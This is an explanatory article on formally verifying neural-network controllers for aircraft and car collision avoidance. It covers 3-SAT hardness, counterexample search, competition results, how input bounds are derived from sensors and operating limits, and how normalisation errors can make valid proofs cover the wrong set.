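The checking half of the proof is simple. If someone claims that an input violates the requirement, anyone can run the network on it and look at the output. For the other half, Katz and colleagues turn a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

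1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three parts are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one part is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. The network computes "not r" as 1 − r. It adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output is n exactly when every clause is true. Since network inputs can be real numbers other than 0 and 1, the full proof adds ReLUs that force each input close to one of those two values.

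A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. But the theorem is about the worst case, so it does not imply that a trained collision-avoidance network is as hard to verify as one built to encode a 3-SAT formula.

### Searching for a counterexample

Finding a violation can take much less computation than proving that none exists. The simplest way to look for one is to sample inputs from the box and run the model on them. *Projected gradient descent* is more directed. It starts at some input, calculates how a small change in each measurement would change the score, and takes a step that lowers the score. If the step leaves the box, the search moves back to the nearest point inside. It then repeats the process from the new point.

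In the original braking example, the score s falls by 1 for each extra metre of gap and rises by 1 for each extra metre per second of closing speed. The search therefore raises the gap and lowers the closing speed until it reaches the corner (20, 10), where s = 2. This is the true minimum, but the search doesn't prove that. If the range of closing speeds starts at 8 m/s instead of 10 m/s, the same search ends at (20, 8), where s = 0. Running the model once on that input confirms that it is a counterexample to s > 0.

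Gradient search fails where the slope is zero, because it has no direction to follow. The made-up network from the first section is flat except for a narrow spike between 0.50 and 0.51, so a search that starts anywhere in the other 99 per cent of its box never moves.

SoundnessBench, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for gradient search to find. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, a teaching tool that runs projected gradient descent and then computes linear bounds without splitting, found no counterexamples among the 60 problems. α,β-CROWN, whose developers also designed the benchmark, found 45.

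A failed search for a counterexample therefore does not prove the claim, even if the search was long and sophisticated. Most verifiers still search first, because finding a counterexample disproves the claim and makes further computation unnecessary. On most of the ACAS Xu problems that have a counterexample, α,β-CROWN found one in about a third of a second.

### What each answer proves

A *sound* verifier never reports a false claim as proved. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always either proves or disproves the claim. Interval arithmetic is sound, but it is not complete even with splitting, as the corner at (20, 8) showed. Linear bounds without splitting are also sound but incomplete, and splitting on ReLUs makes them complete.

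Katz and colleagues prove that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but their program rounds numbers, so the proof does not fully cover it. PyRAT's developers, quoted by Kaulen and colleagues, claim both properties for their tool on ReLU networks. A complete verifier can still run out of time, because completeness does not limit how long it takes to reach an answer.

| Answer | What it proves | What remains open |
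|---|---|---|
| SAT | The requirement fails at the returned input, provided that a run of the network confirms it | How many other inputs fail, and how far the failing region extends |
| UNSAT | Every input in the box meets the requirement, provided that the verifier is sound | Every input outside the box, and every other requirement |
| Unknown | Nothing | Whether the claim is true: the method gave up without a proof or a counterexample |
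| Timeout | Nothing | Whether the claim is true: the method might have settled it with more time |

Engineers can sometimes use partial results from a solver that timed out. If the solver had stopped after three splits in the interval example, it would already have proved the requirement for all closing speeds from 12.5 to 30 m/s. That is a valid claim about a smaller box, but engineers can use it only if the solver reports which branches it finished.

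SAT and UNSAT also differ in how an outsider can check them. A SAT answer comes with a counterexample, a small set of input values, and the competition's organisers check it by running the network on those values. In 2026 they counted 955 incorrect results for a new tool called Agate, whose developer reports that a late bug had made its counterexamples invalid. An UNSAT answer comes with no such evidence. If two tools disagree, the organisers require a valid counterexample from the tool that answered SAT, and accept UNSAT if it cannot supply one. A wrong UNSAT therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds the violation.

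To expose such errors, the competition includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas whose answers the organisers know in advance. Four tools answered all 100 correctly in 2026, while SuperSimple gave 14 answers that counted as incorrect. The scoring discourages guessing because a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and an incorrect answer loses 150.

Even so, a tool can earn points for UNSAT without a proof. SobolBox spreads sample points evenly over the box, refines the most extreme outputs and answers UNSAT if none of them violates the requirement. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, SobolBox earned credit for 115 UNSAT answers. All 115 agree with proofs from other tools, but an engineer who had only SobolBox's answer would not have a proof.

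### The Reluplex experiment of 2017

Reluplex extends the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It represents each ReLU by an input variable and an output variable, and initially allows values that do not satisfy the ReLU. The solver then repairs the assignment step by step, correcting first the values that lie outside their bounds and then the pairs that violate their ReLU. Each repair may cause another violation. The solver splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Many ReLUs never need that many repairs, so the method avoids most of the 2³⁰⁰ branches.

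Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers, using two ACAS Xu networks and eight simple queries that all had solutions. Each solver had four hours per query. Two of the five solved none, two solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds per query.

They then checked the ten safety properties. φ1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds in total, just over four and a half days, and about 1.5 million case splits. That averages some 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum. For every property, the solver had far fewer than 300 nested splits in force at any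 one time.

A separate experiment shows how quickly proof time grows with the width of the box. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that the advisory for a chosen input stays the same when every measurement changes by up to δ. For one such input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, at 0.1. Making the box ten times as wide in each direction therefore made the proof take more than 2,000 times as long.

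### Current tools on the same networks

In VNN-COMP 2026, each tool had 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the newcomer Vibecheck solved all of them, each with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. CORA solved 184, and NeuralSAT and nnenum solved 183 each. SuperSimple solved only 92, which suggests how much splitting contributes.

Ladner and colleagues number the problems without naming the properties, but the pattern of answers fits the order φ1 to φ10. On that reading, the comparison with 2017 looks like this:

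| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 41 networks proved in 394,517 s, 4 timeouts | 45 networks proved in about 70 s |
| φ5 | Proved in 19,355 s | Proved in 3.2 s |
| φ6 | Proved in 180,288 s | Proved in 10.3 s |
| φ7 | Timeout | Counterexample in 1.8 s |
| φ9 | Proved in 99,634 s | Proved in 2.1 s |
| φ10 | Proved in 19,944 s | Proved in 1.6 s |

Better algorithms account for only part of the gain, because PyRAT ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card, and its times exclude start-up. But a speedup of several thousand times on φ1, including the four networks that Reluplex could not settle, is far more than newer hardware alone is likely to explain. The leading tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound and process many branches at once on the graphics card.

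The timeout in 2017 left open whether φ7, the property with the wide box from the first section, was true. Six tools later found a counterexample in under eight seconds, so it is false. SuperSimple and SobolBox, which rely on search to find violations, did not.

Six of the other counterexamples do not reveal faults. Three are to φ3 and three to φ4, on the same three networks, and their positions in the list match those of the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out of φ3. Most of the remaining counterexamples are to φ2, which had already failed on most networks in 2017.

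The new ACAS Xu benchmark on monotonicity produced no proofs at all. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its claims.

A benchmark on adaptive cruise control, also new in 2026, shows that SAT and UNSAT can both earn full points for the same problem. Of its 50 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and PyRAT found counterexamples to 17. That adds up to 51, so the two tools must have contradicted each other at least once. Neither lost points, probably because of the competition's tolerance for near misses, described in the previous section.

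Vibecheck's developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and it came second overall in 2026 with no incorrect results in the main track. Anyone can check its counterexamples by running the network, but its UNSAT answers are only as reliable as the program that produced them. This is also true of verifiers written by hand, and even α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for solvers to provide a proof with every UNSAT answer.

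## Deriving the bounds from sensors, data and operating limits

The braking example used assumed bounds of 5 to 20 m for the gap and 10 to 30 m/s for the closing speed. A solver does not check whether these bounds match real conditions, so engineers have to justify both ends of every interval. If the justification is weak, it is unclear which real encounters an UNSAT answer covers.

### Where the two ends of an interval come from

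The easiest bounds to find are in the sensor's data sheet. Suppose a radar's data sheet gives a range of 0.5 to 150 m. A proof over that interval covers every gap the radar can report while it works as specified, but not faulty readings or vehicles it cannot see. The rated range can also be wider than the range in which the sensor is reliable. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, worked with a small racing car that steers by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Such sensors usually reach further than 5 m, but the team found their unit unreliable beyond that distance and reduced the range to 5 m. A sensor's range is also usually too wide for a single requirement, since a car should not brake for every vehicle within 150 m.

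The vehicles' physical limits bound quantities that no data sheet lists. If two aircraft each fly at 50 to 70 m/s, the ratio of their speeds lies between 50/70 and 70/50. Engineers know these limits for their own vehicle but have to assume them for the other one. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built HorizontalCAS, the simplified relative of ACAS Xu from the first section. They fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s and let the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second. Their guarantees do not cover an intruder that turns at 2 degrees per second, which a real one could do.

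Engineers can also take bounds from the *operational design domain*, the declared set of conditions in which the system may operate. According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects evidence that a model behaves stably across this whole domain, including its edges. A proof over the domain covers all permitted operation, as long as something keeps the vehicle inside it. A prototype's domain can be much smaller than the real system's. Christensen and colleagues note that the full state spaces in the aviation standards are up to four orders of magnitude larger than the tables they compressed.

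Some operating conditions, such as fog, have no natural scale to put bounds on. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) created a scale by blending a clear and a foggy simulated camera image of the same spot, where 0 is the clear image and 1 is the foggy one. They used this scale on small networks that keep a car in its lane, and calculated how far each disturbance could shift the steering on average along the route. They expressed the result as a fraction of the shift the car can tolerate, so a value above 1 is a failure.

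For a network trained only in clear conditions and tested on a city road, the shift at full strength was within tolerance, at 0.69 in fog and 0.37 in low sun. But at intermediate strengths it reached 1.01 in fog and 1.87 in low sun, so checking only the two ends of the range would have passed a network that fails between them. In simulated driving, the network left its lane on every lap in both conditions. Those laps used the full-strength images, so the intermediate peaks do not explain the failures, and the tolerance may be too lenient. The domain also mattered, since a network trained the same way for a highway stayed in its lane in fog, and the proof succeeded there.

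Engineers can also take the bounds from recorded data, using the smallest and largest recorded value of each input. A proof over the resulting box covers everything in the recordings and everything between the extremes, but later encounters can fall outside it. Suppose engineers have recorded 10,000 encounters, and the next 10,000 arise independently under the same conditions. The highest closing speed among all 20,000 is equally likely to fall in either half, so there is a 50 per cent chance that the new encounters exceed the recorded maximum. If conditions change, the chance may be higher. The recorded maximum can also be too high, because a single corrupted reading can stretch the box.

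Data can instead show where to place many small regions. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe a method that groups recorded inputs with the same label into clusters. A solver then finds a distance from each cluster's centre within which the network provably keeps that label. These regions tend to be larger than those around single recorded points, but the proofs do not cover inputs that fall between the regions.

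Finally, an expert can describe a situation and translate it into bounds, as Katz and colleagues did for the ACAS Xu properties. A proof over those bounds does not cover situations the expert did not think of, or parts of the description that the bounds do not capture.

### Six scenarios for an aircraft network

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) used expert scenarios to check a network that steers an aircraft around an intruder. The network was trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. In simulation, it lost points for coming within 2,000 m of the intruder and gained points for returning to its route. Unlike ACAS Xu, it had no reference table of correct answers, so the requirements had to come from people's expectations. Bellotti, Berta and colleagues later applied the expert-scenario approach to cars in *Robustness Verification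 of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*.

The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction. One input is the intruder's speed divided by the ownship's, minus 1. If both speeds are between 50 and 70 m/s, this input can range from −0.286 to 0.4. The study's interval of −0.3 to 0.4 matches this range with the lower end rounded outwards. Rounding inwards would have excluded some real encounters.

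Liu and colleagues wrote input bounds and an expected response for each of six encounters:

- The aircraft meet head-on, and the ownship should turn.
- The intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship should turn.
- The intruder flies close alongside in the same direction, and the ownship should not turn towards it.
- The intruder flies close alongside in the opposite direction, and again the ownship should not turn towards it.
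- The intruder approaches from the right, and the ownship should turn left.
- The intruder is far away, and the ownship should make no strong turn.

The solver Marabou found violations in five of the six, although the network had already flown in a controlled test with two real aircraft. Liu and colleagues concluded that training had not covered these critical situations well enough.

In another check, they used a physical limit to choose the bounds. They placed the intruder exactly 2,000 m away, flying at the same speed as the ownship, and asked whether the network could let the distance shrink. For intruder angles between 0 and 180 degrees, the distance shrinks over the next second if the ownship's turn, counted as positive to the right, is greater than the relative heading. The ownship can turn at most 3 degrees in that second, so the distance cannot shrink at relative headings of 3 degrees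 or more and always shrinks at −3 degrees or less. The network's output makes a difference only between these values, so they limited the search to that interval. They found a violation at every intruder angle they tried.

They also tested how much the inputs could change around five chosen points before the turn switched direction. At one point, a change of 0.02 in the network's rescaled inputs, small enough to come from sensor error, switched a strong left turn to a right turn.

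### The true state and the measured state

The *true state* is the actual position and motion of the vehicles, and the *measured state* is what the model receives. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes the steps between them: a sensor observes the true state, an estimator converts the observation into an estimated state with some error, and the controller acts on the estimate. A rule such as "brake when the gap is 20 m or less" normally refers to the true gap, but the model receives only an estimate of that gap.

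The verification claim must therefore cover the errors too. If B is the box of true states and E the box of possible errors, the claim becomes

**for all x in B and all e in E, R(f(x + e))**

In the braking example, suppose the gap reading can be wrong by up to 1 m either way and the closing speed by up to 0.5 m/s. The true gap still lies between 5 and 20 m, but the reading can be anywhere from 4 to 21 m. Likewise, true closing speeds of 10 to 30 m/s can produce readings from 9.5 to 30.5 m/s. The score is still s = c − g + 12 throughout this larger box, so its minimum is at the largest gap and the lowest closing speed:

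s(21, 9.5) = 9.5 − 21 + 12 = 0.5.

The score is positive, so the claim still holds. With errors of up to 1.5 m and 1 m/s, the worst reading becomes (21.5, 9), where s = −0.5. The model then fails to brake for a vehicle that is really 20 m away and closing at 10 m/s. The two cases differ only in the quality of the sensor.

More generally, if the gap error is at most a metres and the speed error at most b metres per second, the minimum score is 2 − a − b. The requirement therefore holds as long as a + b is below 2. Engineers can use this limit as a specification for the sensor, in which a more precise speed measurement can make up for a less precise gap measurement.

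If the original proof's bounds apply to readings, the proof is still useful but covers fewer true states. With errors of 1 m and 0.5 m/s, every possible reading stays inside the original box only if the true gap is between 6 and 19 m and the true closing speed is between 10.5 and 29.5 m/s. Quoting "5 to 20 m" as the range of true gaps would overstate it by a metre at each end.

Enlarging the box works here because the requirement is the same for every input in it. Suppose instead that the model returns a deceleration, which must be large enough for the car to stop closing on the vehicle ahead before reaching it. If the deceleration is constant, it must be at least c²/(2g), where c and g are the *true* closing speed and gap. The solver then needs both the true state, which determines the required deceleration, and the measured state, which determines the model's output. *Collision Avoidance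 Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) includes both. It assumes that each measured quantity lies within a fixed distance of its true value, and calculates the vehicles' actions from the measurements and their motion from the true state.

Other studies explicitly leave out measurement error. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, list perfect sensor information among the favourable assumptions of their analysis. This assumption does not weaken their main result, because they found the system unsafe even with it, but it would matter much more if they had found the system safe.

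### Where the error bounds come from

A small error in a measurement can cause a large error in a quantity derived from it. Suppose a tracker calculates the closing speed from two gap readings taken 0.1 s apart. If each reading can be wrong by 1 m, their difference can be wrong by 2 m and the closing speed by 20 m/s. That is as large as the whole range of closing speeds in the braking example. Averaging over more readings reduces the error but adds delay.

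Errors also vary from place to place, and using the largest as the bound everywhere may make the box too wide for any proof to succeed. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes splitting the state space into regions of low and high error and estimating a separate bound for each from recorded data. Each bound holds only with a stated confidence. If there are five regions and each bound has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5 per cent. An UNSAT answer based on all five therefore holds with at least 95 per cent confidence, even though the solver's reasoning is exact.

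Engineers often assume that sensor errors follow a Gaussian distribution, which has no largest value, so they have to cut it off somewhere. A common cutoff is three standard deviations, which covers 99.7 per cent of errors in a single reading. Two independent readings both fall within the limits 99.5 per cent of the time. With 305 readings, all of them do so only about 44 per cent of the time, so more than half of the noisy inputs lie outside the box. At five standard deviations, only about one input in 5,700 lies outside it, but the box is much wider and the proof is harder.

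### A parking agent under sensor noise

The parking agent that Bellotti and colleagues studied receives 305 LiDAR distances, 61 from each of the last five scans, along with some signals from the car. It returns commands for throttle, brake, steering and reverse. The agent controls a simulated Audi in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and reaches its parking space in about 96 per cent of attempts.

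The team took one recorded input from each of three successful parking attempts in which other vehicles were close. For each input, they wrote two sets of dangerous commands. One set combined a throttle of at least 0.9 with a steering value of −0.75 or less and almost no braking, meaning strong acceleration to the left. Marabou returned UNSAT for all six combinations of input and command set, so the agent did not give any of the dangerous commands.

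They then added noise to the LiDAR distances and repeated each check 1,000 times at each noise level. They used Gaussian noise and *pixel noise*, which replaces some distances with entirely different values. As the noise grew, violations first became more common in almost every test, reaching 11 per cent for the left-hand acceleration in one of them. With still more noise, violations usually became rarer because the agent often stayed where it was. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that heavy collision penalties in training had taught it to move only when that seemed safe.

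These results are closer to testing than to proof. When the input is a single recorded point, running the network once gives the same answer as the solver, and 1,000 noisy copies amount to 1,000 tests. If none of them produces a violation, the violation rate is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for that recorded scene and that kind of noise. The results also depend on the thresholds, since an acceleration to the left with a throttle of 0.89 would not count as a violation. Bellotti and colleagues name verification over input ranges as future work, which would turn their checks into claims about a box.

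### Readings that an interval misdescribes

An error bound of ±1 m assumes the reading stays near the true value. This assumption fails when a sensor *saturates*, meaning it reports its maximum range for anything further away. Suppose the gap sensor in the braking example has a maximum range of 20 m, but the car still measures closing speed correctly. A vehicle 20 m away and one 100 m away, both closing at 10 m/s, give the same reading of (20, 10). The score is 2, and the model brakes for both. If the model must brake for the near vehicle but must not brake for the distant one, no network can meet both requirements, because it receives the same input in both cases.

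A similar problem arises with the code that a tracker sends when it has no vehicle to report, such as a gap of 200 m and a closing speed of 0. Stretching the box to include this code would make it cover gaps from 5 to 200 m and closing speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. The claim would then require the car to brake for a vehicle 100 m away that is closing at 10 m/s. The score there is −78, so the solver returns SAT, but the error is in the box, not the model.

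If the box leaves out (200, 0), the code for no detected vehicle, verification will not reveal a different failure. When the tracker misses a vehicle 10 m ahead, the model receives this code and does not brake. The engineers should give the code its own requirement, which they can check with a single run of the model. But if they require braking at (200, 0), the car will brake on every empty road. The model cannot distinguish a missed vehicle from a clear road by this input alone, so the system needs another source of information, such as a second sensor or a memory of earlier readings.

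Missing values also multiply the number of cases when there are many readings. If any 5 of 21 LiDAR rays can fail, there are 20,349 combinations. Each needs its own box, with the failed rays fixed at the maximum range and the others within their normal error. One large box could cover them all by letting every ray vary from its normal value up to the maximum, but it would also contain intermediate readings that the fault never produces, and these could cause spurious violations.

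Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) met the same problem in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* when they modelled noise with neural networks. A neural network is continuous, so it cannot jump from a normal reading to the maximum without producing the values in between. They instead trained a classifier to predict which rays would fail, then set those rays to the maximum range.

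*Delay* causes an error that depends on speed. Suppose the gap reading is 0.1 s old and both vehicles keep their speeds. The reading is then too large by 0.1 · c, which is 1 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s and 3 m at 30 m/s. A plain interval has to allow for the largest error, so it extends to 23 m at every closing speed. At (23, 10) the score is −1, and the solver returns SAT. Yet a vehicle closing at 10 m/s never causes an error of 3 m. Writing the reading as g + 0.1c, where g is the true gap, gives

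s = c − (g + 0.1c) + 12 = 0.9c − g + 12.

The minimum over the true box is 1, at (20, 10), so the claim holds. The relation between reading and true gap is linear, so a solver that accepts linear constraints can use it directly.

If the closing speed reading is also 0.1 s old, the engineers need a limit on how fast the speed can change. Suppose the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s² while the car keeps its speed. The true closing speed could have risen from 9.2 to 10 m/s since the measurement, in which case a true gap of 20 m corresponds to a reading of 20.96 m. The score is 0.24, so the claim still holds, but with much less than the original margin of 2.

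At aircraft speeds, even a short delay can cause an error larger than the width of an input range. At the closing speeds in property φ3, a distance reading that is 0.2 s old is too large by about 390 to 480 ft, which is more than the width of the property's 300 ft distance interval.

Input intervals cannot describe a delay that comes after the model's output. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) considers pilots who may still be following any advisory from the last few seconds. With a three-second delay, safety was no longer guaranteed. For example, a pilot might climb past the intruder before reacting, and then follow an outdated advisory to descend.

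### A racing car that steers by LiDAR

Ivanov and colleagues tested several of these issues on a one-tenth-scale racing car that drives through hallways with right-angled turns. A neural network controller receives LiDAR distances and returns a steering angle. The car avoids walls rather than other vehicles, but the tests show what happens when real sensors behave differently from the model used in a proof.

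The team put the bounds on the car's true state instead of on its readings. The car starts somewhere within a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway and drives for seven seconds. It must never come within 0.3 m of a wall. An *observation model* calculates every reading from the car's position and heading. It finds which wall each ray hits, then divides the car's distance from that wall by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the shortest line to the wall. If no wall is in range, the reading is 5 m.

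A single error bound for all rays would fit badly because, by this formula, the same turn of the car changes some readings much more than others. For a wall 0.75 m away, a ray pointing straight at it reads 0.75 m, and turning the car by one degree changes that by about 0.1 mm. A ray 80 degrees from that direction reads 4.32 m, and one more degree raises the reading to 4.79 m. At 82 degrees, the distance is 5.39 m, so the sensor reports its maximum of 5 m.

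The proof tool, Verisig, divided the starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide and tried narrower ones where the proof failed. It completed the proof for 10 of 12 controllers that used 21 rays, compared with 1,081 in a full scan from this sensor. It nearly completed a proof for one controller with 41 rays but did not complete any for controllers with 61.

The team then drove all twelve 21-ray controllers in a real hallway of the same dimensions, ten times each with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times each with the hallway unmodified. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. Grouping the published results by how hard the proof was gives:

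| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| 7 proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| 3 proved only with 0.2 cm pieces | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| 2 with no completed proof | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

In the covered hallway, about nine runs in ten were safe, and Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the proofs correlate strongly with safe driving there. However, the two unproved controllers did just as well, so these runs are not evidence that proved controllers are safer. In the unmodified hallway, the seven controllers that were easiest to prove did best. Their training may partly explain this, because six of the seven were trained with one algorithm and all the others with a different one.

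One controller with a completed proof crashed in all ten of its unmodified runs. The proof was correct for the modelled hallway, but the observation model did not include laser beams that fail to return. When a beam glances off a shiny surface and does not return, the sensor reports 5 m, as if there were no wall. For rays that did return, more than 90 per cent of readings were within 5 cm of the model's prediction. A bound of ±5 cm would therefore have covered most readings but excluded the ones that caused the crashes.

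The team reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five random rays near the turn. Four controllers then completed between 24 and 83 per cent of their runs safely, and attempts to train a controller to cope with the missing rays failed. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses a controller from this line of work and treats inputs with three or five missing rays as outside the controller's training conditions. Waite and colleagues instead added a component that restores corrupted readings before they reach the controller. They proved that, with this component and under their model of failing rays, the car could navigate the hallway safely.

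## Carrying the bounds from physical units into the network's inputs

Engineers who have justified their bounds in metres or feet still have to convert them, because a network rarely receives measurements in those units. Training works best when all inputs have a similar size, so developers rescale each measurement first. The usual formula for this *normalisation* is

**x' = (x − m)/r**

The network receives x' = (x − m) / r, where x is the physical measurement and the constants m and r are typically the mean and range of the training data. The reverse conversion is x = m + r · x'. A solver that works on the network alone needs bounds on x', and the conversion must use the same m and r as training did.

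### Converting one interval by hand

A copy of an ACAS Xu network file on auro.re lists the constants in its header. For distance, m is 19,791.091 ft and r is 60,261 ft. The distance interval of property φ3, 1,500 to 1,800 ft, therefore has the normalised bounds

(1,500 − 19,791.091)/60,261 ≈ −0.303531

(1,800 − 19,791.091)/60,261 ≈ −0.298553.

Both normalized bounds are negative because both distances are below the mean. The interval is now only 0.005 wide, and a change of 0.001 corresponds to about 60 ft.

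The same constants explain the odd distance bound in φ1, which applies to intruders at least 55,947.691 ft away. This distance is exactly 0.6 on the network's scale, so someone probably chose the bound on that scale and then converted it to feet.

φ1 also limits an output: the score for "clear of conflict" may be at most 1,500. The network returns normalised scores, so this limit needs converting too. With the constants that Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, use for the scores, it becomes (1,500 − 7.519)/373.95 ≈ 3.991. If someone left 1,500 in the query, the claim would allow scores up to about 561,000 and prove almost nothing. The other nine properties only compare scores with each other, and rescaling all five scores in the same way does not change their order.

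### Valid proofs about the wrong set

A solver cannot detect a wrong conversion. It checks the claim over whatever normalised box it receives, and you can only tell which encounters that box contains by converting it back to physical units with the right constants.

Suppose the braking model takes a gap normalised with m = 40 m and r = 80 m, and the physical box covers gaps of 5 to 20 m and closing speeds from 8 m/s upwards. The model fails at a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 8 m/s, where its score s is 0. The correct normalised bounds for the gap are −0.4375 and −0.25. An engineer who uses a mean of 45 m from an older data set gets −0.5 and −0.3125 instead, which the network treats as gaps of 0 to 15 m. The lowest score in that box is 5, so no input there gives the violation s ≤ 0, and the solver returns UNSAT. The proof is valid, but it does not cover the failure at 20 m.

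A wrong range moves each bound in proportion to its distance from the mean. The ACAS Xu header gives 0 and 60,760 ft as the smallest and largest distance, so someone might reasonably assume a range of 60,760 ft instead of 60,261. That is only 0.8 per cent too large, but the bounds of φ3 lie about 18,000 ft below the mean, so each would move up by about 150 ft. The solver would check distances of roughly 1,650 to 1,948 ft and miss the lower half of the intended interval.

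Swapping two inputs can reverse the meaning of a requirement. φ1 describes a fast ownship, at 1,145 ft/s or more, and a slow intruder, at 60 ft/s or less. The normalised bounds are at least 0.45 for the ownship and at most −0.45 for the intruder. Swapping them gives a box with an ownship at 100 to 155 ft/s and an intruder at 1,140 to 1,200 ft/s. Swaps are harder to notice after normalisation. A bearing of 1,500 radians is obviously wrong, but the normalised values of all five inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.68, so a misplaced bound still looks plausible.

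Rounding can also remove part of the box. The table shows what happens to φ3's distance interval when someone keeps only three decimal places.

| Rounding | Normalised bounds | Distances covered (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| To the nearest value | −0.304 to −0.299 | 1,472 to 1,773 |
| Dropping the extra digits | −0.303 to −0.298 | 1,532 to 1,833 |
| Lower bound down, upper bound up | −0.304 to −0.298 | 1,472 to 1,833 |

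Only the last row covers the whole interval from 1,500 to 1,800 ft. The rule is therefore to round lower bounds down, towards minus infinity and not towards zero, and upper bounds up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes how verifiers that use interval arithmetic apply the same rule whenever the computer cannot represent a bound exactly.

Rounding the bounds outward keeps an UNSAT result valid, because a proof over the larger box also covers the smaller one. However, it can produce a SAT answer at, say, 1,820 ft, which is outside φ3's range and therefore not a counterexample. Converting the returned input back to feet reveals this, and keeping more decimal places in the bounds removes most of the extra range.

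The ACAS Xu properties round the upper limit on relative heading inwards, to 3.141592, just below π, so an intruder flying in exactly the opposite direction lies outside the box of φ3. The network file rounds the same limit outwards, to 3.141593. The proof does not cover the gap between 3.141592 and π, although this gap is less than a millionth of a radian wide and hardly matters in practice.

### The embedding gap

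The conversion also separates the proof about the vehicle from the proof about the network. Engineers can state a controller's requirements in metres and seconds and prove that any controller meeting them keeps the vehicle safe, but solvers prove statements about a network's normalised inputs and outputs. Someone still has to show that the solver's statement, combined with the conversions, implies the physical requirements. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) calls the lack of a practical method for this step the *embedding gap*, after the "embedding" of physical quantities in the network's input space.

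They argue that existing tools suit only the steps on either side of the gap. Neural network solvers do not handle arbitrary conversion code. *Interactive theorem provers*, in which people write proofs that a computer checks, can be used to reason about such code, but large networks are hard to represent in them. A normalised requirement can also be too long and obscure to write by hand. The usual practice has been to write the requirement separately for training, the solver and the theorem prover, and to trust that the three versions agree.

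Some inputs have no meaningful values between their permitted ones. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) give the example of a yes-or-no input encoded as 0 or 1 in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Engineers usually give the solver the whole interval from 0 to 1, because listing the two cases separately requires more computation. The solver may then return a violation at 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

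### A car controller in Vehicle

Vehicle is a specification language and compiler that lets engineers write the requirement once, in physical units. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a car that must stay on a straight road in a crosswind. The example has no second car to avoid, but the conversion works the same way as for a vehicle-interaction model.

The road is 6 m wide, so the car's position must stay within 3 m of the centre line. The position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 m, so readings on the road lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading p, and returns a change v in the car's sideways velocity. The requirement is

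−1.25 < v + 2x − p < 1.25.

The term 2x − p is where the next reading would be if the car drifted as far as it did in the last step. The network's output must cancel this term to within 1.25 m. Sensor errors can add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 m, and the wind can change by at most 1 m per time step. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 m from the centre. Daggitt and colleagues prove in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, that a controller meeting the requirement keeps the car on the road at every step.

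The Vehicle specification consists of a few short definitions. One declares the network as a function from two numbers to one. `normalise` adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8, which turns the range from −4 to 4 m into 0 to 1. (In the formula above, m = −4 and r = 8.) `safeInput` contains the sensor bounds, and `safeOutput` applies the network to the normalised readings but states the requirement in metres. The property itself is one line:

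```
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

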